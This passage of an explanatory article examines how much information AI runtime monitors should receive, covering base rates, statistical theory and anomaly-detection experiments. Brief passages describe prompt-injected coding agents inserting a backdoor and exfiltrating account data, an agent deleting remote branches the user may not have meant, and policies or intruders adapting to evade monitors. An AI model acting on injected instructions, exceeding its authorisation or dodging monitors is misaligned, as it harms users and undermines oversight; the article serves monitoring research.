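# Should AI monitors see more than the system they watch needs to see?

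## What a monitor can be shown and how its success is measured

Runtime monitoring means watching a system while it works and raising an alarm when something seems wrong, early enough for a person or a program to step in. The idea is older than modern AI. In fields such as aviation, a safety monitor observes a machine's inputs, internal states, outputs and surroundings, and compares them with safety rules that experts wrote beforehand. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, explain why this approach works poorly for neural networks. Engineers use a network to find the runway in a camera image because nobody can write rules for doing so, and the numbers inside the network mean little to a safety expert. Many newer monitors therefore learn from data which patterns tend to accompany failure.

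The *policy* is the AI system that does the task, such as classifying images, steering a robot or writing software. The *monitor* is a separate system that observes the policy or its surroundings and raises the alarm. A *signal* is any quantity or record that a monitor can receive. An all-signals monitor gets everything its designers can collect, while a minimal-information monitor gets a small set that they chose deliberately. The hard choices are mostly about *task-irrelevant* signals, which do not help the policy do its task under normal conditions.

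### The signals around a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by running commands and editing files. When a programmer asks it to fix a failing test, the agent writes out some reasoning (its *chain of thought*), runs a command, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it is done. A monitor could read the programmer's instructions, the commands, the results and the chain of thought. It could also read the agent's *activations*, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes text, or the logs of the machine that runs the commands, which record which programs started, which files they opened and which addresses they contacted.

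In practice the ordinary records hold much less. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, doesn't export such records until an operator turns the export on. Even then they cover tool names, durations, model names and token counts, and omit the content that the agent reads and writes. Anthropic's *Monitoring* page lists separate switches for the user's instructions, the agent's replies, the details of its commands, the output of its tools and the entire conversation, all off by default. The default records could show a monitor that the agent used its command line for four seconds, but not what it ran.

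A monitor can also be shown logs from the machine the agent runs on. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that collects events from the operating system's kernel and, separately, the decrypted messages between an agent and its language model. In its example, an agent is tidying up code when a web page with planted instructions leads it to insert a backdoor. A monitor inside the agent's software records a successful "execute script" call, while a monitor on the machine records a shell process writing to a file. Each record looks normal, and the problem is visible only when the two are read together and compared with the original request.

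In one test of AgentSight, a hidden instruction led an agent to send a file of account information to an outside server. AgentSight combined 521 low-level events into 37, and a second language model that read the result judged the agent's actions inconsistent with its stated goal. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often the same setup would flag honest work. AgentSight slowed the agent by 2.9% on average across three tasks. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLoupe* that AgentSight loses track of an action that runs later or in an unrelated process. Their own tool labels the files and connections that each model call touches, with an average overhead below 8%.

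### What "seeing more" can mean

People who argue that a monitor should see more than the policy may have quite different things in mind.

- **Signals the policy never receives.** The machine logs above belong here, since the coding agent has no access to them in the normal course of its work. So does a temperature sensor on a robot whose controller uses only a camera.
- **Signals the policy receives but ignores.** An image classifier receives every pixel, and so it receives the overall brightness of the picture. A good one gives the answer "cat" in bright light and in dim light alike. A monitor could track the brightness anyway.
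- **Records of the policy's own working.** Activations and the chain of thought are the main examples. Activations contain no new facts about the world, because the network computes them from its input, but they do show what the policy made of that input.

Evidence about one of these does not carry over to the others. For example, finding that machine logs reveal intrusions would not be a reason to think that brightness readings or activations improve an image classifier's monitor.

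A monitor may also see less than the policy does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports that *AlignmentCheck*, a publicly released monitor for language-model agents, reads the user's request and the agent's tool calls but never the results that the tools return. Anthropic withholds both the tool results and the agent's own prose from one of its monitors. For monitors that read text, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) separates those that get only the prompt from those that also get the output or the chain of thought. It defines the value of reading the reasoning as the monitor's score with the reasoning minus its score with the prompt alone. It is useful to compare any signal in this way with what the monitor could already do without it. A monitor can also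 see more than the policy in one respect and less in another, for instance if it has the machine logs but no chain of thought.

### Unusual, mistaken or unauthorised

What a monitor needs also depends on its job. If the job is to flag anything unusual, the monitor can be an *anomaly detector*, which learns what normal looks like and flags departures from it, without examples of the problems it is meant to catch. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* is a similar task that involves deciding whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. Both respond to *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions of training and the conditions the system now meets. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) divides such shifts into changes of surface, such as a new visual style, and changes of meaning, such as a selfie uploaded to a food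 classifier. The classifier may still recognize a hot dog in odd lighting, but none of its labels is correct for the selfie.

Predicting the policy's errors is a different job, and Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that it is the one that matters for safety. They define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs on which it is correct,

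$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the true answer for input $x$. A perfect error monitor raises an alarm on every input outside that set and on none inside it. It follows that the right alarms depend on the particular model. Swap in a better classifier and some of them become false, although nothing about the images has changed.

Guérin and colleagues illustrate the difference between detecting unusual inputs and detecting errors with a classifier of small photographs. The classifier is right on 93.7% of the original test images. Its accuracy falls to 80.4% when brightness is altered to level 2 on their scale, 55.2% at level 3 and 37.9% at level 4. An anomaly detector that rejected every level-2 image would be working correctly, since those images do differ from the training data. But it would be a poor error monitor, because it would discard about four right answers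 for each wrong one. The classifier also gets 6.3% of the unaltered images wrong, and there is no particular reason to expect an anomaly detector to flag those.

Then there is the question of whether anybody authorised an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code project), after which the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. Deleting a branch is a routine operation, and the agent may have made no technical mistake. What matters is whether the user meant the copies on the server or only those on the user's own machine. Computer security has long drawn a similar line. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, contrasted anomaly detection, which treats everything unusual as suspect, with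 "policy detection", which checks behaviour against a list of what is undesirable. ("Policy" there means a set of rules, as it usually does in security.)

The best set of signals can differ for each job. If the monitor is meant to notice anything unusual, giving it a wide range of signals makes sense, because nobody knows in advance where the anomaly will appear. For predicting a classifier's errors, a brightness reading is useful only if brightness affects the classifier's answers or is correlated with something else that does. For checking authorisation, the monitor can hardly do without the user's instructions, and even a complete log of processor temperatures can't replace them. Readers of a result showing that a signal "helps monitoring" therefore need to check which of these jobs the experimenters scored.

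### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

Most monitors score each case and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold the operator sets. Two rates describe the monitor's performance at that threshold. *Recall*, also called the true positive rate, is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. A monitor that flags everything has 100% recall but also a 100% false positive rate, so neither rate means much without the other.

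To compare monitors without settling on a threshold, researchers usually report *AUROC*, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. As Google's *Classification*, a teaching page on machine learning, puts it, this area equals the chance that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. (In anomaly detection the convention is often to treat the normal cases as the "positive" ones, as Yang and colleagues do. That swaps the meaning of the two rates but leaves AUROC the same.)

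AUROC covers thresholds that no operator would use, so it can fall even when a monitor improves at the threshold an operator would choose. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a 2026 study of monitors that read a language-model agent's activations, a change to the training objective lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. At a threshold meant to hold the false positive rate under 10%, the same change raised recall from 77.8% to 81.1% and reduced false alarms. The result was exploratory, and a version aimed at a 5% limit made recall considerably worse, but it shows that ranking monitors by AUROC can differ from ranking them at the operating threshold.

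### When dangerous actions are rare

A larger problem is that none of these measures reflects how common bad cases are. If a policy takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, a monitor with 90% recall catches 90 of the dangerous ones. The number of safe actions it also sends to the reviewer depends on the false positive rate, which applies to the other 999,900 actions.

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
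|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

The last column is the monitor's *precision*. With $\pi$ for the share of cases that are bad, $R$ for recall and $F$ for the false positive rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, the result depends mostly on the false positive rate $F$. In this example, raising recall from 90% to 100% would add ten true alarms, while cutting $F$ from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false ones.

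In the classic statement of the problem, Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. Two attempted intrusions affect about ten records each, so 20 of the million records are bad. With a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 58% of alarms would be real. With perfect recall and the same false positive rate, about two thirds would be. Axelsson doubted that detectors could reach so low a false positive rate and still catch a useful share of intrusions, and expected a security officer who faced mostly false alarms to learn to ignore them all. Axelsson assumed the traffic figures and guessed at the officer's reaction, but the same calculation can be done with other traffic figures.

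The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors that look for hijacked agents in the records of their tool calls. One had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but with 2% of sessions under attack, it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every true one. This problem was hard to see in the published evaluations they audited, because attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases and no evaluation varied the share. The effect is even starker in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), where agents failed in 87% of test runs and precision was 0.97 or higher. At a recall of 57.6% and a false positive rate of 5%, precision would be 0.38 if one run in twenty failed and 0.10 if one in a hundred did.

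A monitor's false positive rate also depends on the unit being counted. Axelsson counted log records, and Abbasi and colleagues counted whole sessions. If errors are independent, a false positive rate of 0.1% per action would produce at least one false alarm in about 18% of harmless 200-action sessions.

### The case for each side

The case for showing a monitor everything is that designers don't know how the system will fail next. If they choose signals based on past failures, the monitor will be suited to those failures and may miss new ones. Signals irrelevant to the task may be valuable because a fault or an intruder can disturb something nearby while the policy's inputs and outputs still look normal. A monitor that sees only what the policy sees may also share its blind spots. Operators can later set the monitor to ignore a useless signal, but they can't recover data that nobody recorded.

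One argument for giving a monitor only a few signals is that every signal varies for harmless reasons, which causes false alarms. Where harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by ten thousand to one, a little extra variation can produce enough false alarms to hide the real ones. A monitor with more signals also has to learn more about what normal behavior looks like, usually from the same limited set of examples. If the signals include the policy's own explanations, the monitor may come to treat them as true. Collecting more data also costs money and exposes users' private material. An engineer may be able to work out why an alarm went off from five signals, but with five thousand is more likely to raise the alarm threshold instead.

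## What statistical theory says about adding signals

Statistics can support both sides of this disagreement, because the effect of adding signals depends on what is known about the failure the monitor is meant to detect. If it is known exactly how harmless and dangerous cases differ, more signals can only help. But a monitor based only on what normal cases look like can lose most of its recall when signals are added, even if those signals are accurate and free.

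### Why an ideal monitor never loses

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) gave the basic result. It uses "experiment" to mean any source of observations whose probabilities depend on the true state of the world. A monitor's signals fit this definition, where the state is whether an action is harmless or dangerous. Experiment $P$ is more informative than $Q$ if, for every decision, a decision-maker with $P$ can match any expected loss attainable with $Q$.

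Blackwell (1953) observed in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that when there are only two states, the comparison depends only on the rates of two kinds of error, which for a monitor are false alarms and misses. In *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019) state the condition that for every test based on $Q$, there is a test based on $P$ that makes neither kind of error more often.

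Blackwell's theorem states that $P$ is more informative than $Q$ exactly when $Q$ is a garbling of $P$, meaning that someone with only the observations from $P$ could generate observations like those from $Q$ by adding noise or discarding detail. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a modern proof. Dropping a signal is a simple garbling. A monitor with 100 signals can imitate any monitor that has five of them by ignoring the other 95, so the best possible monitor with all 100 is at least as good as the best possible monitor with five of them.

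The theorem is much less help in choosing between two small sets when neither contains the other. Mu and colleagues stress that most pairs of experiments can't be ranked. One of their numerical examples translates easily into alarms. Alarm A goes off in 2/3 of bad cases and 1/3 of harmless ones, while alarm B goes off in 8/9 of bad cases and 2/3 of harmless ones. If the operator can tolerate a false positive rate of 1/3, A is better, because the operator would have to ignore half of B's alarms at random to get down to that rate, which leaves a recall of 4/9. At a false positive rate of 2/3, B is better: its recall is 8/9, whereas A topped up with random alarms reaches only 5/6. A designer who can afford either system logs or the chain of thought may face the same kind of choice. (Some pairs that can't be ranked on one observation can be ranked after many independent ones, which is the main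 subject of Mu and colleagues.)

The *data processing inequality* is closely related to Blackwell's theorem. If a monitor receives a signal $X$, no function $f(X)$ can separate harmless from dangerous cases better than $X$ itself. For example, a summary of a log can't contain more information about an intrusion than the log. Likewise, a perfect monitor that already had a neural network's input and a copy of the network would gain nothing from seeing its activations.

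None of this explains how to build the ideal monitor. For two fully specified possibilities, the Neyman–Pearson lemma does. Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability of seeing signals $x$ in a harmless case and $p_1(x)$ the probability in a dangerous one. The monitor computes the likelihood ratio

$$L(x) = \frac{p_1(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. No other test with the same false positive rate has higher recall. If the signals are independent of one another within each kind of case, the ratio is a product with one factor per signal. A signal that behaves identically in harmless and dangerous cases contributes a factor of 1, so the ideal monitor ignores it automatically.

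Suppose that two independent signals each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in harmless cases, and that the failure raises both means to 2.

1. With one signal, the monitor raises an alarm above 2.33, a value that harmless cases exceed 1% of the time. A dangerous case exceeds it whenever its random variation is greater than 2.33 − 2 = 0.33, which happens about 37% of the time.
2. With both, the likelihood ratio depends only on their sum. Dividing the sum by $\sqrt{2}$ brings its standard deviation back to 1, so the alarm threshold is still 2.33. The mean in dangerous cases is now $4/\sqrt{2} = 2.83$, and about 69% of those cases exceed the threshold.

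Recall nearly doubles with no increase in false alarms, although neither signal is impressive alone.

A signal that the failure doesn't affect can still help if it explains harmless variation in a signal that the failure does affect. For example, a hidden program might raise a processor's temperature by 2 standard deviations, while most of the usual variation in that temperature comes from the room, with a correlation of 0.9. A monitor can't detect the program from the room's temperature alone. But if it subtracts the variation due to the room, the standard deviation of the processor's temperature falls to $\sqrt{1-0.9^2} = 0.44$ of its original value. The same rise now equals 4.6 standard deviations, and recall at a 1% false positive rate increases from 37% to 99%. This is probably the best theoretical argument for collecting signals that look irrelevant, and designers can easily overlook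 it if they assess each signal separately.

### Why an anomaly detector can lose

The likelihood ratio requires $p_1$, which describes how signals behave when something is wrong. An anomaly detector has only $p_0$, so it must treat every departure from normal as potentially important.

A standard way to do this is to measure the *Mahalanobis distance* between a case and the average harmless case. If $\mu$ is the vector of harmless means and $\Sigma$ is the matrix of variances and covariances, the squared distance is

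$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ puts the signals on a common scale and corrects for correlations between them. When the $d$ signals are independent, the formula reduces to a sum, $D^2 = z_1^2 + \dots + z_d^2$, where $z_i$ is how many standard deviations signal $i$ is from its mean. A large departure raises the score by the same amount whichever signal it appears in.

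Now suppose that a failure shifts one signal by 4 standard deviations, that all signals are independent and normally distributed, and that the operator again accepts a false positive rate of 1%.

**Watching only the signal that shifts.** In 1% of harmless cases, $z^2$ exceeds 6.63, which means $z$ is beyond ±2.58. (The threshold would be 2.33 if the direction of the shift were known in advance.) A signal whose mean has moved to 4 lands beyond 2.58 in about 92% of cases.

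**Adding 99 irrelevant signals.** The score of a harmless case is now a sum of 100 squares, with a mean of 100, a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200} \approx 14.1$, and a 1% threshold of 135.8. The failure adds $4^2 = 16$ to the mean, which brings it to 116, and raises the standard deviation to about 16.2. A typical dangerous case therefore scores about 20 points below the threshold. The noncentral chi-squared distribution gives a recall of about 11.5%.

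If the detector monitors the other 99 signals but not the one that shifts, nothing it monitors changes in dangerous cases. It therefore flags dangerous cases exactly as often as harmless ones, and recall is 1%.

Most of the loss in the second case comes from summing the signals. A detector could instead check each signal separately and raise an alarm if any one is extreme enough. To keep the overall false positive rate at 1% with 100 signals, it would need to set each threshold at about 3.89 standard deviations. It would then catch about 55% of the failures. The table compares the two rules.

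| Signals watched, including the one that shifts | Threshold for the sum $D^2$ | Recall from the sum | Recall from the largest departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 92% | 92% |
| 10 | 23.2 | 58% | 76% |
| 100 | 135.8 | 11.5% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 1,107 | 2.5% | 35% |

Irrelevant signals hurt under both rules, but far less under the second. So when an experiment finds that extra signals made an anomaly detector worse, the way the detector combined them may be part of the cause.

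But the sum does better than the largest-departure rule when the failure is spread across many signals. Suppose the failure moves all 100 signals by 1 standard deviation each. At a 1% false positive rate, any single signal would reveal it about 6% of the time, and the largest-departure rule would catch it about 18% of the time. The sum would catch it more than 99% of the time, because the failure now adds 100 to the mean score instead of 16.

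Correlation can also help the anomaly detector. In the example of the processor and the room, a detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance accounts for the correlation without anyone having to describe the failure. Its recall rises from about 28% with the processor's temperature alone to about 95% with both temperatures.

Operators often need a false positive rate well below 1%. At 0.01%, the detector that uses only the shifted signal would catch 54% of the 4-standard-deviation failures, while the one that sums 100 signals would catch about 0.6%. When dangerous actions are rare, then, noise from irrelevant signals reduces detection even more than the table suggests.

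### Distances in high dimensions

People often attribute such losses to the "curse of dimensionality", a loose name for several problems with data that have many attributes. One is that distances become more alike. For independent signals, the standard deviation of $D^2$ in harmless cases is 14% of its mean with 100 signals and 1.4% with 10,000. A case can still stand out when there are many signals.

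Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, reject that conclusion. If an outlier departs from the usual pattern in every attribute, more attributes make it easier to find. In one simulation, they gave every point 100 attributes and varied how many were relevant. They placed an outlier 2 standard deviations from the mean in the relevant attributes and drew its other values at random, like those of any other point. They then scored the outlier by comparing the density of points around it with the density around its neighbors. They concluded that irrelevant attributes can mask an outlier. Their survey, *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data*, likewise distinguishes the concentration of distances from "irrelevant attributes concealing relevant information".

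The obvious remedy, searching for outliers within smaller groups of attributes, is hard to apply. Zimek and colleagues point out that different attributes may matter for different outliers, so there may be no single smaller set that suits them all. There are also too many groups to try. A detector with 100 signals has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and each group it checks is another chance for a false alarm.

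The same tutorial warns that scores from different numbers of attributes aren't comparable, and that thresholds are very sensitive to the number of attributes. In the example above, an operator who expanded a monitor already in use from one signal to 100 and kept the old threshold of 6.63 would get an alarm on practically every harmless case. The scores may still rank cases well even when their values mean little, so the operator has to set a new threshold.

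### How much the designer has to know

The 4-standard-deviation example gives a rough idea of how good a designer's guess about the failure has to be to justify watching a single signal. Watching one signal catches 92% of failures if the designer has picked the right one, and 1% otherwise. It therefore beats summing all 100 signals if the guess has more than about a one in nine chance of being right, and it beats the largest-departure rule if that chance is above about 59%. A designer who picked at random would be right 1% of the time and should watch everything.

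The size of the shift affects the exact figures but not the general conclusion. If the designer knows which failure to expect, it is better to use a small set of signals, or a large set with a monitor that weighs them by relevance. Otherwise a large set is better, although the monitor will be worse at detecting any particular failure.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that a better anomaly detector can't avoid the trade-off for every possible failure. Their proof covers detectors that turn each case into a score and decide from that score alone, even if the normal distribution is known exactly. Unless the score preserves essentially everything about the case, some abnormal distributions produce the same distribution of scores as normal data. For these, recall equals the false positive rate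 at every threshold, so the detector does no better than guessing.

For example, if an agent uses 100 commands equally often, a detector that scores each command by how rare it is gives them all the same score. If the agent then starts issuing just one of them over and over, the scores don't change, so the detector misses the switch. A detector that scored whole sequences would catch it, but the theorem applies to sequences too, so that detector would miss other changes. The example in which the detector missed the one signal that shifted is an especially simple case of this. Adding that signal removes this blind spot, but by the theorem, others remain.

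How much the theorem matters in practice depends on whether anyone expects the failures in the blind spot to occur. Its proof constructs abnormal distributions to defeat a given score, and these may not arise naturally or from an intruder's actions. Zhang and colleagues write that every test "trade[s] off power" between different alternatives, so comparing tests makes sense only after specifying which alternatives matter. The two rules in the table show this trade-off, with the sum better for diffuse failures and the largest departure better for concentrated ones.

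That paper tries to explain a specific failure of generative models, which learn the probability of each possible image. Models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to photographs of animals and vehicles, so detectors that flagged improbable images did worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the learned probabilities. They argue that an endless supply of animal and vehicle photographs would contain no house numbers, so an accurate model would give house numbers a probability of zero. They also show that a small error is enough to cause this failure, so a model can have it and still generate good images.

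Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that accuracy would not be enough. For continuous signals, such as temperatures or durations, a model learns a probability *density*, and density depends on the units in which the data are recorded. If $z = f(x)$ is an invertible change of representation in one dimension, then

$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

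Density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together. Recording the logarithm of a duration instead of the duration keeps all the information but can change which cases have the lowest density, and hence which ones a detector flags. One transformation even makes the density the same everywhere, leaving nothing to flag. Le Lan and Dinh also note that infinitely many regions contain 95% of normal cases. Choosing one takes prior knowledge about what counts as an anomaly.

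These two explanations are compatible. If a failure produces signals that never occur in normal operation, a perfect model gives them zero density in any representation, so a better model is the solution. Le Lan and Dinh assume that every value has some chance, however small, of occurring in normal operation. That assumption seems closer to the case of a monitor watching an agent's commands, because most commands have legitimate uses.

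### When detection is learnable

The results so far grant the detector perfect knowledge of normal cases. Real detectors learn from examples, and Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, a 2022 conference paper, asked when learning can succeed. Their learner sees $n$ normal examples, collectively $S$, and no abnormal ones. It must then classify normal inputs correctly and reject abnormal ones. They call the problem learnable if some algorithm $A$ satisfies

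$$\mathbb{E}_S\!\left[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0,$$

for every mixture $D$ of normal and abnormal data under consideration. $R_D$ is the expected error and $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of classifiers that the algorithm may choose from. In words, with enough normal examples the algorithm must come close to the best available classifier, whatever the abnormal data turn out to be.

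If any mixture of normal and abnormal inputs is possible, no algorithm manages this except in trivial cases. The main obstacle is overlap. Where normal and abnormal inputs look alike, the best decision depends on how common the abnormal ones are, and a training set without abnormal inputs contains no information about that. Even without overlap, the problem is unlearnable if, roughly, the set of classifiers has limited flexibility, includes a classifier that rejects any given input, and includes classifiers that accept infinitely many inputs.

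The positive results require restrictions. When normal and abnormal data don't overlap and the classifiers are fully connected neural networks, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that the result guarantees little for realistic amounts of data. More usefully, Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable for images when the abnormal ones differ clearly from the normal ones in both meaning and style. They conclude that different scenarios need different algorithms and that no algorithm should be expected to work in all of them. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, so the impossibility doesn't come only from having to choose a threshold.

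In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) observe that OOD detection "works reasonably well in practice" despite the theory. They distinguish uniform learnability, which requires one guarantee that covers all cases, from a weaker non-uniform kind, in which the amount of data needed can vary from case to case. Under the weaker standard, several of the negative results become positive, and the paper provides algorithms for the learnable cases. A designer could therefore have a method that eventually works without knowing beforehand how many examples it will need.

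Neither group's theorems show that a small set of signals is better in itself. Extra signals can remove overlap, the most serious obstacle, because two actions that look the same in the tool-call record may look different in the machine's logs. Extra signals also can't create overlap, since cases that differ on five signals still differ when 95 more are added. But they do enlarge the space of possible inputs that the detector has to learn from the same examples.

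### Where the assumptions fail

Blackwell's theorem guarantees that a better monitor *exists* when there are more signals. Whether a designer can find it depends on several assumptions, the first of which is that there is enough data. In the worked examples, the detector was given the mean and variance of every signal. With 100 signals, a real detector has to estimate 100 means and 5,050 variances and covariances. If it estimates them from 200 harmless cases, new harmless cases will have an average $D^2$ of about 204, compared with 100 when the values are known exactly. The textbook threshold of 135.8, which is meant to flag 1% of harmless cases, would then flag about 97% of them. With estimates from 1,000 harmless cases, it would still flag about 8%.

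An operator can correct this by setting the threshold using harmless cases that the detector hasn't seen, but this lowers recall. It is also difficult when the false positive rate must be low. At a rate of 0.01%, 10,000 harmless cases produce one false alarm on average, which is too few to show whether the threshold is right. A likelihood-ratio monitor also needs examples of the failure, which are usually much scarcer than harmless cases.

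The theorems also assume a reader that extracts everything the signals imply. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains how much this assumption matters. A pseudorandom generator turns a short secret key into a long string of digits. An observer with unlimited computing power could try every key and discover the pattern, but an observer with realistic resources cannot distinguish the string from noise. Similarly, an encrypted log gives a monitor more information in the mathematical sense, but the monitor cannot use it.

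Computation can produce *usable* information for such limited observers, despite the data processing inequality. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules in some sense already implied everything it learned, but no person or program could have read it directly from them. This is why activations can be worth showing to a real monitor, since the policy has already partly interpreted its input. Summaries can help for the same reason. AgentSight's condensed record of an attack can't have contained anything that the full log lacked, but it may well have been easier for a language model to judge.

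Extra signals can also make a limited monitor perform worse. Blackwell's theorem guarantees that they do no harm only when the monitor knows which ones are useless and ignores them. A language model reading a long record may give weight to details that an ideal monitor would discard.

Finally, the mathematics assumes that $p_0$ and $p_1$ are fixed, so dangerous actions look the same whatever the monitor watches. This assumption is reasonable for a failing sensor or a change in the weather, but less reasonable for a policy rewarded in training for avoiding alarms, or for an intruder who knows which logs the monitor reads. In those cases, adding a signal may change the behavior it was meant to reveal. In some economic models where the watched party reacts, the watcher does better by seeing less.

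## Experiments on detectors that see only what the watched model has learned

The theory above took a monitor's signals as given. In practice, many detectors for neural networks read only the policy's *features*, not the raw input. Features are the activations in one of the policy's last layers, where the network has reduced an image to a few hundred or a few thousand numbers from which it picks an answer. The policy computes them anyway, and they are much easier to compare than pixels. But a detector that reads only features can't respond to anything the policy has discarded. Experiments on this problem are probably the best empirical argument for giving a monitor signals that the policy doesn't use, although some also show how much irrelevant signals can impair detection.

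### How training discards an input

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, explained the problem with a made-up task. Each case has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The correct label is the sign of $x_1$, except that noise occasionally flips it. The other input, $x_2$, has nothing to do with the label.

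1. The most accurate possible rule is to answer with the sign of $x_1$. No learning algorithm can improve on it by using $x_2$.
2. A network trained for accuracy therefore gains nothing by representing $x_2$, and its features may leave it out.
3. A case then arrives with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 1000$, which is nothing like the training data.
4. A detector that reads both inputs gets a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1,000,001, when 9.2 would be enough for an alarm at a 1% false positive rate. A detector that reads features containing only $x_1$ gets a score of 1, which is perfectly ordinary.

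The second step shows only that the network *may* drop $x_2$. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect this in *Beyond the Class Subspace*. Training usually includes a small penalty on large weights. In a linear model, any weight on $x_2$ adds to the penalty without improving the predictions, so the best solution sets that weight to zero. In real networks, the weight may not reach zero. With a weight of 0.001, an $x_2$ value of 1000 would still move the feature by 1, but a value of 10 would move it by only 0.01.

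Van Amersfoort and colleagues thought that whether a monitor should raise an alarm in this case depends on what $x_2$ is. An extreme value is presumably worth knowing about if $x_2$ is a medical measurement, but the network is right to ignore it if $x_2$ is the temperature on a distant planet. The training data can't show which of these $x_2$ is, because it is useless for predicting the label in both cases.

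The network's answer in the example also remains correct, so a monitor meant to predict errors should not flag it unless extreme values of $x_2$ tend to come with a change in the rule that connects $x_1$ to the label. That is plausible for the medical measurement, because the usual rule may fail for a patient with an extreme reading, but it isn't plausible for the planet.

### Forcing the network to stay sensitive

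One remedy is to change the policy so that its features keep more of the input. The classifier that van Amersfoort and colleagues built maps each image to a point and compares it with a central point for each class. The farther the image is from the nearest center, the less certain the classifier is. To stop it from ignoring changes in the input, they added a penalty to its training:

$$\lambda \left[\, \Big\| \nabla_x \sum_c K_c \Big\|_2^2 - 1 \right]^2.$$

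Here $K_c$ is the image's closeness to the center of class $c$, and the gradient $\nabla_x$ measures how fast the total closeness changes as the image changes. The penalty grows if the total changes too fast or too slowly, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. A version that penalized only changes that were too fast didn't work; a network whose output never changes with its input would incur no penalty under it.

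They trained the classifier on small photographs of animals and vehicles and tested whether its uncertainty could distinguish these from photographs of house numbers. The penalty raised AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 and lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%, or about one more mistake per hundred images. When they trained on pictures of clothing and used handwritten digits as the unfamiliar images, the effect was small and mixed. The best setting raised AUROC from 0.948 to 0.955 without lowering accuracy, but the strongest settings lowered both.

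An ordinary classifier already scored 0.906 on the house numbers, so much of the improvement came from fixing a weakness of the new design. Five ordinary classifiers combined scored 0.933. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of the penalty speculative, because the penalty affects sensitivity only in the direction in which the output is currently changing. In the two-variable example, a network that responded to $x_1$ at the required rate but not to $x_2$ would incur no penalty.

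### Missing features and distracting ones

A detector that reads a classifier's features can fail because the classifier never learned the features that would reveal the novelty, or because it learned them but the detector can't identify them. Li, Lu and colleagues tried to measure how much each problem contributes in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025).

In one small demonstration, a classifier learned to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, because its task had not required features that separate the two. A Mahalanobis detector using those features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

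The main experiment used four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The novel images were textures, nature photographs, and objects from outside the 1,000 categories (a set known as ImageNet-OOD). Li and colleagues compared three ways of reading the same features:

- **An ordinary detector** applied the Mahalanobis distance to all the features, using only ImageNet to define what is normal.
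- **A detector with the right features** applied the same distance to a smaller number of directions in the feature space. The experimenters chose these directions with the novel images in hand, keeping whichever of 32, 64, 128 or 256 gave the best result.
- **An oracle** learned to separate ImageNet from the novel images using labeled examples of both, and was then tested on images it hadn't seen.

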